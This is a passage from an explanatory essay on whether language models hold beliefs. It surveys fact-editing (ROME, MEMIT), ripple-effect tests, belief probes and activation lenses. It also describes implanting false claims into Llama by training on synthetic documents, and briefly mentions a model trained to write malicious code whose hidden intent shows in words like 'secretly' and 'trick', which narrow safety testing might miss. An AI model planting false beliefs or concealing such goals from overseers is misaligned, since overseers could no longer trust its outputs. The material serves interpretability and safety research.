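where Λ points from the old value towards the new one and C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text. For any other key k, the value changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k). The edit therefore has its full effect when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and also affects any subject whose key overlaps with the tower's.

Several related answers changed. When the researchers asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, GPT-J recommended a train to Rome. In response to another prompt, which also didn't mention Rome, it placed the tower across from the Vatican, with the Colosseum a few blocks away.

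Those two examples were selected, but the researchers also tested 2,000 edits to GPT-J, counting a success whenever the model gave the right answer a higher probability than a specified wrong one. ROME succeeded on 99.1% of rewordings of the edited fact. On facts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, that should not have changed, the score was 78.9%, down from 83.0% before any edit. Ordinary training on the new fact did nearly as well on rewordings, at 96.6%, but scored only 10.3% on the similar subjects. Someone who used ordinary training to change the premise could easily have concluded that the model derives the Louvre's location from the Eiffel Tower's.

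Chalmers discusses the Eiffel Tower edit as a case of editing a system's beliefs, and points out two weaknesses. The edit works in only one direction, so the model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It also depends on the particular words used, since networks handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He concludes that the method doesn't seem to have found a robust representation of the proposition.

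Both weaknesses make sense given how ROME works, since a prompt that doesn't contain the tower's name won't produce its key. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the edit as working for new prompts that include the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues say that such associations have a direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. An edit to a single matrix therefore also produces the reversal curse.

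It's also unclear whether GPT-J inferred that the tower was near the Vatican. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a network's internal features before and after a Paris-to-Rome edit. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church were among those that appeared most strongly, while features for French history disappeared. So the edit may have given the tower a general association with Rome, which would be enough for the model to mention the Vatican. To separate association from inference, researchers could ask the edited model how old the tower is. Someone who learned only that the tower stood in Rome would still say it dates from the nineteenth century, but a model that only associated it with Rome might call it ancient.

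### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the consequences of edits on a much larger scale. They edited thousands of facts from Wikidata into five models of the time, and counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. In one example, they gave the musician Prince a new sibling. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-2, the smallest model, answered correctly after the edit.

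| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The edited fact followed by another | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Another fact followed by the edited one | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
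| A fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

They also asked about the subject under another name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", and every method answered correctly at least 86.8% of the time. Finally, they checked whether the answers still included Prince's existing siblings, and the results varied widely.

GPT-2 answered all the questions in the bottom row correctly before the ROME edit but got 62.4% of them wrong afterward, even though the edit gave no reason for those answers to change. So a changed answer is almost no evidence that the answer depended on the edited fact, unless it changed to the one the premise supports.

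The models kept their old answers less often than the low scores suggest. For each of three models, Cohen and colleagues took 200 questions that the model got wrong after a ROME edit. The model gave its old answer to only 20.5% to 27% of them. Otherwise it gave a response like "unknown" or another wrong answer. Only the old answers are what we would expect if the model stored the conclusion separately, and even those could come from another premise or a second copy of the edited one.

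ROME did as well on the questions about Paisley Park Records, which never mention Prince, as on those that name him. This is a problem for a simple account in which the edit depends on the subject's name. If the network identified Prince only after the edited layer, the edit should rarely have affected the answer. GPT-2 may often have identified him early enough to use the edited entry, but the test doesn't show this.

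Edits to well-known subjects had fewer of the right consequences. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 53.8% when the researchers chose subjects at random and 5.5% when they chose popular ones. They suggest this is because popular subjects are connected to more facts. We would also expect this result if models had stored more conclusions about famous people separately, since far more text states those conclusions directly.

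Cohen and colleagues got the best results when they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With this method, Llama's average score was 29 points higher than with ROME. GPT-3, which they could test only this way, scored between 77.7% and 90.3%. Any conclusions these models had stored were still in their weights, so a stored conclusion doesn't always override one the model can derive from its prompt.

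All of these tests score short answers. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, found that an edit's score on short texts is only very weakly related to how well it holds up in longer ones. Researchers were still proposing new remedies for ripple effects in 2026, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

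### Implanting facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success by training models on many documents written as though a false claim were true. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting reasons and some of the claim's consequences. They then had a language model write news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

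They compared this with two other methods. One put the claim in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, using the most effective of 20 attempts at a persuasive prompt. The other was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, which they used to edit in each statement from the description. They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
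- earlier events that didn't happen but easily could have, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call *belief depth*, or how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny (robustness), and whether the model's activations represent the claim as they represent true statements.

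One of the claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when 350°F is usual. To measure generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much a bakery spends maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim better than the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Models trained on the documents and models given the system prompt did well on all of these. The claim about gravity even affected a trained model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others.

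The two successful methods differed in how well the claim held up when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with the system prompt often gave the claim up. The trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model using details from the invented world. Measuring generality alone would have missed this difference, because a system prompt can lead a model to use a claim widely, rather like someone playing a part, without making it keep the claim when challenged.

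Robustness is a less obvious sign of belief. A person who hears a good argument against a false belief ought to give it up, and doing so doesn't show that she never believed it. An implanted claim should therefore be compared with an ordinary belief of similar plausibility, to see whether the model gives up both about as easily. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and found that letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward models for criticising what they already accept.

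Training did not fully instil belief in the egregious falsehoods. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Schwitzgebel's in-between cases of belief. Someone who looked only at the physics problems would have said without hesitation that the model believed the law.

The results from inside the network also depended on plausibility. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were egregious. It did the same when the claims were given in a system prompt, which suggests that a model can pass this test without lasting belief. The researchers then implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and trained probes specifically to tell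 them apart. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it. The false documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

It's hard to tell from these experiments how much the models derived. The invented worlds included some of each claim's consequences, so the documents may have taught the model those directly. When the researchers trained on rewordings of the description instead, the claim generalised less well, so the variety of contexts evidently mattered. The maintenance estimate is better evidence of derivation, because it requires several steps and the documents are unlikely to have given the figure. A cleaner test would be to choose a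 consequence in advance, remove every document that states or assumes it, and see whether the model still reaches it.

### Suppressing the belief behind a wrong answer

After implanting a premise, researchers look for its consequences. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from a wrong answer back to the premise behind it. For example, a model that says swallows have gills may be relying on the false belief that swallows are fish.

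To find such beliefs, they give the model the question and its own wrong answer, and have it fill in the fact that leads from one to the other. Their search looks for a sentence b that is likely given the question x, and that makes the answer y likely:

P(b, y | x) = P(b | x) × P(y | x, b).

They do the same with the correct answer to find a true belief. *Unlearning* then means adjusting the weights to make the false sentence less probable, and here they make the true sentence more probable at the same time.

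The three models tested had about 7 billion parameters each. Their accuracy on questions they hadn't been trained on rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. Training on the answers alone didn't have this effect. On one set of questions, such training corrected 92.6% of the errors that one model, OLMo, had made in the training set, but OLMo's accuracy on new questions fell from 42.9% to 39.6%. So the sentences seem to be related to how the models reach their answers.

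But the method doesn't show that a model used the sentence it supplied, because the formula favours any sentence that would make the answer likely, even one the model never relied on. Researchers could investigate this with the premise test, by suppressing only "Swallows are fish" and then asking whether swallows lay eggs in water and whether they have scales. If the model had been using that belief, its answers to these questions should improve too.

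Niwa and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit beliefs, but by their origin. An explicit belief is a proposition that appeared in the training data and that the model took in directly. An implicit belief is one that the model put together from other information. This differs from the distinction between stored and derivable propositions. That City 50337 is Paris is an implicit belief on their definition, yet the model seems to have stored it. And the finished addition network computes even the sums that were in its training data. We can learn from the training data whether a model was taught a proposition, but not how editing the proposition's premises will now affect the model's belief in it.

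### Training a model on its own conclusions

If edits to a model don't spread to their consequences, one remedy is to generate those consequences and train the model on them too. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) start with a document, which can be a trusted source or a new fact from a user. They have the model generate statements that the document implies or contradicts, use the model to estimate which are likely to be correct, and train it on those. For example, given the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, the model generates the statement that the UK is famous for country music.

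The aim is a model that is both coherent and complete. It is coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible with each other. It is complete if, whenever it gives P high probability and P implies Q, it also gives Q high probability. Together, these properties amount to closure. Akyürek and colleagues consider closure necessary for a truthful model, and approximate closure an important feature of human belief.

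"High probability" has to mean something like the probability that the model would call the statement true. It can't mean the probability of writing the sentence, because the probabilities of all the complete texts a model could write add up to 1, so at most one can have a probability above a half. "Implies" is also looser than in logic, since a style of music can originate in a country that isn't famous for it. Small risks of error can therefore add up over a chain of such statements, as they do when a conclusion rests on several uncertain premises.

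Even if the method works perfectly, it brings a model closer to closure by storing more propositions, which it takes from D(S, k) and adds to S. The resulting model answers correctly more often and with less computation, but it also becomes more like the table network. If the user later corrects the claim about country music, the model may still say that the UK is famous for it, because it learned this as a separate statement. Someone would have to run the procedure again from the correction, and it might still miss some of the conclusions drawn from the original error.

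### When the right revision is unclear

The test requires us to know what should follow from an edit, and Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't. They list twelve open problems with defining the task, testing it, and assuming that language models have beliefs to edit. One is that an edit can have many unknown consequences. Another is that common test sentences, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have clear consequences.

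If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps workers moved it there, or perhaps Gustave Eiffel built it there. It could still have been the centrepiece of the 1889 exhibition in Paris only if workers moved it. The sentence used for the edit is compatible with both histories. Abe and Bob disagreed about Ms Smith's vote for a similar reason, since what they should conclude from the news depended on their grounds for what they already believed.

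Cohen and colleagues' rules conflict in the example of Prince's sibling. They say that giving Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is. But one of their rules for generating questions is that siblings have the same mother, which would make the new sibling's mother his mother too. Both answers are reasonable, because the two could be full siblings or half-siblings, so a model that gets one of these questions "wrong" may only have chosen the other possibility.

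Slocum and colleagues ask whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius r at speed v. Under an inverse square law, v²/r is proportional to 1/r², so the time for one orbit is proportional to r^1.5. Under an inverse cube law, it is proportional to r². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year is 5.2^1.5, or about 12, times as long as ours. Under an inverse cube law it would be 5.2², or about 27, times as long. We could choose the strength of gravity to keep the Earth's year as it is, or to keep Jupiter's, but not both unless we also changed their distances from the sun. A model can't determine which to keep from the inverse cube law alone.

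The researchers respond by describing the invented world in enough detail to settle such questions. This makes the expected answers clear, but it leaves the model less to work out, so the test reveals less about how well the model derives consequences. Hase and colleagues use partly artificial data for which an ideal reasoner's probabilities are known, and compare the edited model with that reasoner. This gives an exact standard, but only for a small, simplified world.

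Researchers can also test only the consequences that hold under any sensible revision of the model's other beliefs. If the changed premise is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then the tower is in Italy, whether workers moved it there or Eiffel built it there. A model that says the tower is in both Rome and France has made a mistake, unless it also places Rome in France. This restriction leaves out many interesting consequences, but a failure on the remaining ones is hard to explain as the result of a different sensible revision.

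To find out what a model's conclusion depends on, researchers need to know what that particular model would infer from the new premise, more than what it ideally should infer. They could ask it before the edit and use its answer as the standard. They would need to word the question carefully, because imagining that something had been different can lead to a different conclusion from learning that it is. If Pizarro had died in Trujillo, Lima would presumably still be the capital of Peru. But if the combining model learns that he died in Trujillo, it should conclude that Trujillo is the capital, because its only information about the capital is that it is the city where he died. A prompt that begins with "Imagine that" encourages the first kind of answer, so a reply of "Lima" would not show that the model had stored the capital separately.

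## Reading propositions from a network's activations

Researchers can also try to read propositions from a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A well-known early attempt used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

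### A network that tracks a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when they excluded from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't simply have memorised games.

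They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The activations therefore contained the information, but not in a form that the linear probes could read. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network. The two results could both be right if, for example, the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The disc's colour can be worked out from that fact and whose turn it is, but not by taking a weighted sum of the two.

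To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network got an average of 0.12 moves wrong, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. It did just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. The researchers had to repeat the change in later layers because the network sometimes restored the original colour, presumably by recomputing it from the moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

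Now suppose the network believes that the corner square A1 is black. A1 being black implies that at least one corner is black, but it isn't clear that the network believes this too. A probe for this second proposition would probably succeed, but any probe that can read the four corners can compute the answer from them, so its success would not show that the network represents anything beyond the individual squares. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ propositions of the form "at least one of these squares is black", far more than the 512 numbers each layer has per move.

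The network does have to compute some propositions of this kind. A move is legal if it traps discs in at least one of up to eight directions, so predicting legal moves requires something close to "this traps discs to the left, or to the right, or…". But the board settles many more facts than the network needs to compute. For example, it doesn't need to compute "at least one corner is black", because legality depends on which corner is black. Nor can anyone ask the network about corners, since it only outputs moves. So unless it computes the proposition for another purpose, the proposition is merely implied, however large k is. (Computing it might help a network trained on expert games, since strong players value corners.)

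### Putting names and countries together

The Othello probes chose between three options for each of 64 squares. Sentences can express far more propositions than anyone could train separate probes for. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) therefore built propositions out of parts. They used Tulu 2 13B, an assistant based on Llama 2, and passages that gave the country, job and favourite food of two people.

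For the passage "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", their method works as follows:

1. Probes for names and countries check the activations at each token and report "Greg", "Peru", "Laura" and "Italy".
2. A score measures how strongly the network links each country to each name. The activation for a name is roughly *f* + *b*, where *f* identifies the name and *b* marks what belongs with it. The activation for "Peru" has a mark that matches Greg's, so it scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura".
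3. For each country, the program chooses the name with the highest score. It outputs LivesIn(Greg, Peru) and LivesIn(Laura, Italy).

The model uses these marks to answer questions. When the researchers swapped two people's marks, the model swapped their countries in its answers.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences like these. The method recovered exactly the right six propositions from 97% of new passages in the same style, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations of the stories. Its errors on the stories were mostly small. On average, its output and the correct list shared 90% of the propositions that appeared in either.

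The method also worked when the model's answers were wrong. After the researchers added the instruction "Always answer the opposite", questioning the model recovered all six propositions at most 7% of the time, while the probes did about as well as before. This is good evidence that a model can represent what a passage says and still answer incorrectly. The result is partly to be expected, since a model needs some way of identifying the right answer to avoid it reliably.

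The output omits nearly everything that follows from the passage. It can't include "Somebody lives in Italy", "Greg and Laura live in different countries" or "Greg lives in South America", because every proposition has to pair a name with a country, a job or a food. The output avoids the endless disjunctions in Chalmers's log only because the researchers chose these forms beforehand. The network may well have retrieved "South America" when it processed "Peru", but the output wouldn't show it.

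The method could also misreport what a passage says, because it assigns each mention of a country to exactly one name. Given "Greg and Laura both live in Peru", it would report only one of the two propositions. Given "Either Greg or Laura lives in Peru", it would report one of the two propositions without justification. Given "Greg doesn't live in Peru", it would presumably report that he does. The researchers' sets of propositions didn't include cases like these.

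The program writes out LivesIn(Greg, Peru). The network itself has representations of Greg and Peru, with marks showing that they belong together. A representationalist who thinks of beliefs as inner sentences may want more, such as a single representation of the whole proposition. A functionalist will care more that the network uses the marks as it would use a belief about where Greg lives.

Such representations are harder to find when the facts change during a passage. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on passages about objects in seven boxes. Probes at the final token didn't find a consistent representation of the contents of all the boxes. The model may instead work out what is in a particular box when someone asks, whereas the Othello network keeps track of the whole board. But a failed probe can't establish this by itself, as the linear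 probes on Othello show.

### Probes that separate true statements from false ones

Another approach is to give the network a complete statement and look for a sign that it treats the statement as true. Researchers run many true and false statements through the network and record its activations **z**, usually at the last token. A simple probe then uses the difference between the two averages,

**d** = (average **z** for true statements) − (average **z** for false statements),

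and classifies a new statement as true if **d** · **z** is above some threshold.

A probe like this may detect something other than truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negated sentences. The probes might have been detecting, for instance, whether the words in a statement usually occur together.

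Even a probe that detects truth doesn't show whether the network had stored the statement. Suppose it classifies "Lima is the capital of Peru" as true. The storing model could have retrieved the statement, while the combining model could have worked it out while reading. Both could have the same sign of truth in their activations by the end of the sentence. Giving someone a statement to judge has the same drawback as asking the tourist about zebras, because reading the statement may prompt the judgment.

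One control is to check in which layers the sign of truth appears. If the network has to work a statement out, the sign should appear in later layers for that statement than for its premises. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found probes worked better at later layers as statements became more logically complex. For "A and B", they suggest, a model might first judge A and B separately and then combine the results. But longer or less familiar sentences may also take more layers to process, so the comparison should use statements of similar length and wording. Caution is also needed because Liu and colleagues found that an answer can become readable before the bridge entities.

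A second control is to remove the premise, as in the editing experiments, and see whether a probe still classifies the conclusion as true. This has the same complications as those experiments, such as the possibility that the model stores a second copy of the premise. A probe can also clearly classify a claim as true when the model has no lasting storage of it. Slocum and colleagues' probes did this with false claims that appeared only in a system prompt.

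Researchers also need to check that the network uses the activations that seem to represent truth. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, then changed these activations to see whether its answers changed. A more demanding test would look at answers that don't mention truth. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. If researchers make it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. That change would be good evidence that the representation works like a belief, but it wouldn't show whether the model had stored the claim about umbrellas or had just worked it out.

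### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. This can't be the only standard, since "true" and "widely believed" apply to nearly the same statements in most test sets.
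- *Coherence*: the beliefs that researchers read from it should be consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. Rewording a statement shouldn't change the result, and the method should also work for logical combinations of statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, because the direction in the activations that corresponds to truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
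- *Use*: the model should rely on it when deciding what to write, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

The standards describe a representation that is useful to researchers as well as belief-like, and uniformity in particular is included partly because it is useful. If the network represented truth differently for every subject, the model might still track truth, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on familiar facts to discover what it believes about unfamiliar ones.

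Herrmann and Levinstein don't mention closure, but perfect coherence implies it when a method classifies every logical combination of a set of statements as either believed or disbelieved. Disbelieving a statement here means believing its negation, so a system that believed p and "if p then q" but disbelieved q would have inconsistent beliefs. The same argument applies to any other logical consequence in the set. If the method can also return "no view", perfect coherence doesn't imply closure, because a system can consistently believe p and "if p then q" and have no view on q.

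With degrees of belief, coherence requires less. If the premises p₁, …, pₙ together imply c, the laws of probability require only that

P(c) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(p₁)) + … + (1 − P(pₙ))].

For ten premises with a probability of 0.95 each, this gives the minimum of 0.50 from the earlier example, and for twenty such premises the minimum is 0. A conclusion that follows from a single premise must be at least as probable as that premise, so a perfectly coherent system that gives p a probability of 0.95 must give at least 0.95 to every "p or q". If the system were perfectly coherent, a log of every proposition above some threshold would therefore again contain endless disjunctions.

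In practice, the standard is much weaker than closure. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, and they note that people aren't perfectly coherent either. The standard also concerns how the network judges a statement it has just read, so a network that stores few consequences could meet it by deriving the others as they come up, provided it can do so within one forward pass. Even a model with the reversal curse might meet the standard, since a statement such as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" supplies the name that the model can't retrieve.

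The table network and the rule network are equally coherent until someone deletes a premise, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what coherence should require when a model's beliefs change. A model can change when training alters its weights or when it takes in new information during a conversation, and they doubt that the same requirements should apply to both. Predicting what a model will conclude after a correction would need a standard for belief change in addition to the four standards.

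### Translating activations into words

A truth probe can only classify statements that researchers give it. Other methods identify which words an activation corresponds to, so researchers don't need to guess the content beforehand. One such method, Khandelwal and Pavlick's *logit lens*, passes activations straight to the network's output stage. It often gives unreadable results in earlier layers, where the network represents information differently.

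In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduce a method that corrects for this difference. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. If h is the list of activations at some layer, they calculate how a small change in h would change the final layer's activations, h_final. They average the result over token positions and a thousand prompts:

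J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying h by J converts it into the final layer's representation, and the output stage then scores every token in the vocabulary. Averaging across prompts helps identify what the activation would generally lead the model to say, because a concept might affect the output in an unusual way in any single prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed *spider*, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the representation of *spider* for that of *ant*, the model answered "6". Similar swaps gave the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-hop prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used *spider* to find the number of legs,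 and that the swap didn't work only because the representation of *spider* already included some of the answer "8".

The order in which words appear in the lens's output can also reveal the steps of a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 a little later in the network, and finally 49. The researchers confirmed by activation patching that the intermediate values affected the answer at the same depths. This is much stronger evidence that the model derived the answer than a truth probe classifying "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49" as true, because it shows intermediate results that the answer depends on.

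The part of the activations that a few of the lens's words can express accounts for at most about 10% of their variation, but it seems to matter a great deal for reasoning. In another test with 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers split the representation of each intermediate concept into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping only the first part gave the expected new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping only the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they also kept the concept from re-entering the first part in later layers.

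### Active information that the words miss

These readouts are lists of words, so they have the same problem that Chalmers saw in a log of active concepts. *Spider* could be part of "the animal that spins webs is a spider", "a spider has eight legs" or "this is not a spider". A reader can usually guess which from the context, but the lens doesn't show it. The basic version also detects only concepts that a single token can express. A method like Feng and colleagues' might eventually help combine the words into propositions, but theirs covers only three kinds of statement.

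A more serious omission is information that the model uses but isn't ready to put into words. In one test, researchers gave Claude a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When asked to continue it, Claude broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty places in the prompt. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where Claude broke the lines. The results were similar for eleven passages. So Claude must have had information about line length in both tasks, but a log based on the lens would have included it only when someone asked about the length.

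If researchers looking for a belief ask the model about a proposition and then find it with the lens, the question may have put it there. Leaving out the question doesn't solve the problem, because the proposition might guide what the model does without appearing in the lens. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the model would then have some of a believer's dispositions without yet being ready to report the belief.

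Conversely, a word may appear in the lens when the model isn't relying on it for the task. The researchers also gave Claude passages in Spanish, and *Spanish* appeared in the lens whether they asked Claude to name the language or to continue the text. When they replaced *Spanish* with *French*, Claude said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its answers alone would suggest that it took the passage to be French, but its continuation would suggest Spanish. The replacement seems to have changed one representation of the language but not the information that Claude used to write in it.

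### Beliefs that are inactive

None of these methods can read an inactive belief directly, because such beliefs are in the model's weights. While a model answers a question about spiders, its activations may contain nothing about Peru. The storing, combining and disconnected models from the Lima example could then look the same through the lens, and even a perfect translation of their activations into sentences might not differ between them.

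To learn what a model believes about Peru, researchers have to prompt it on the subject. If they ask for the capital and the lens shows *Pizarro*, they can replace *Pizarro* with another name in the activations to test whether the model uses it to derive the answer. If *Pizarro* doesn't appear, they can't tell from the lens alone whether the model had stored the answer. Repeating this with many prompts would show what the model retrieves or works out in each situation, which is useful information about its dispositions but depends on which prompts the researchers think to try.

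The same limit applies to goals. In a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words *secretly* and *trick*. But a safety team might never see these words if it tested the model only on tasks that gave it no chance to write such code.

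## Attributing beliefs from answers alone

Most people who want to know what a commercial model believes cannot access its activations or weights, so they can only ask it questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test how much people can learn from a model's answers. They infer a single number from some of the model's answers about an event, interpret it as the model's degree of belief in that event, and check whether it predicts the model's other answers.

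### One number behind sixteen answers

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings. The first used medical cases, each describing a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves. In the third, the model read about a social-science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

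Each setting had 500 cases, with 16 questions per case. For a patient, three questions asked how likely the disease was, and one asked whether to screen for it. The other twelve also asked for a decision, but stated the conditions in one of three ways. For example, the model was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or offered a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. In all three, anyone who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at a probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Other versions put the switch at 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

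If z is the degree of belief, the chance of a "yes" to decision j is given by

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z),

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)) and β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose β_j is 2 and the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 20%. It will then say yes 16% of the time when z is 10%, and 88% of the time when z is 40%.

The researchers estimated α_j and β_j from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the most capable models, the stated probability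 alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking such a model for a probability is a surprisingly good way to measure z.

Weaker models also responded to the way a decision was framed. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

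These results cover single decisions about events with two possible outcomes. The researchers left out cases where they couldn't read all 16 answers, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. More fundamentally, a simple risk calculator would pass the test perfectly if it computed the chance of kidney disease and compared it with the stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim only that attributing beliefs is useful for predicting what capable models will do.

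### Judgments that form during reasoning

No model could have stored a view about these patients, so the number reflects a judgment the model derives from the prompt. The prompts also tell the model to write out its reasoning before answering. To see how much the judgment depends on that reasoning, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per setting. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each setting.

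About half the variance in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning it was continuing. If its stated probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those that followed the same piece of reasoning would still have a standard deviation of about 7. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but they usually predicted other answers given after the same piece better.

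This makes it unclear whose belief the number measures. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model might be a separate agent with its own beliefs. They also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Since new evidence in a conversation changes only the model's activations, a model could meet Helton's condition for its current judgment about a patient but not for what its weights store about Peru.

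### What belief in p says about q

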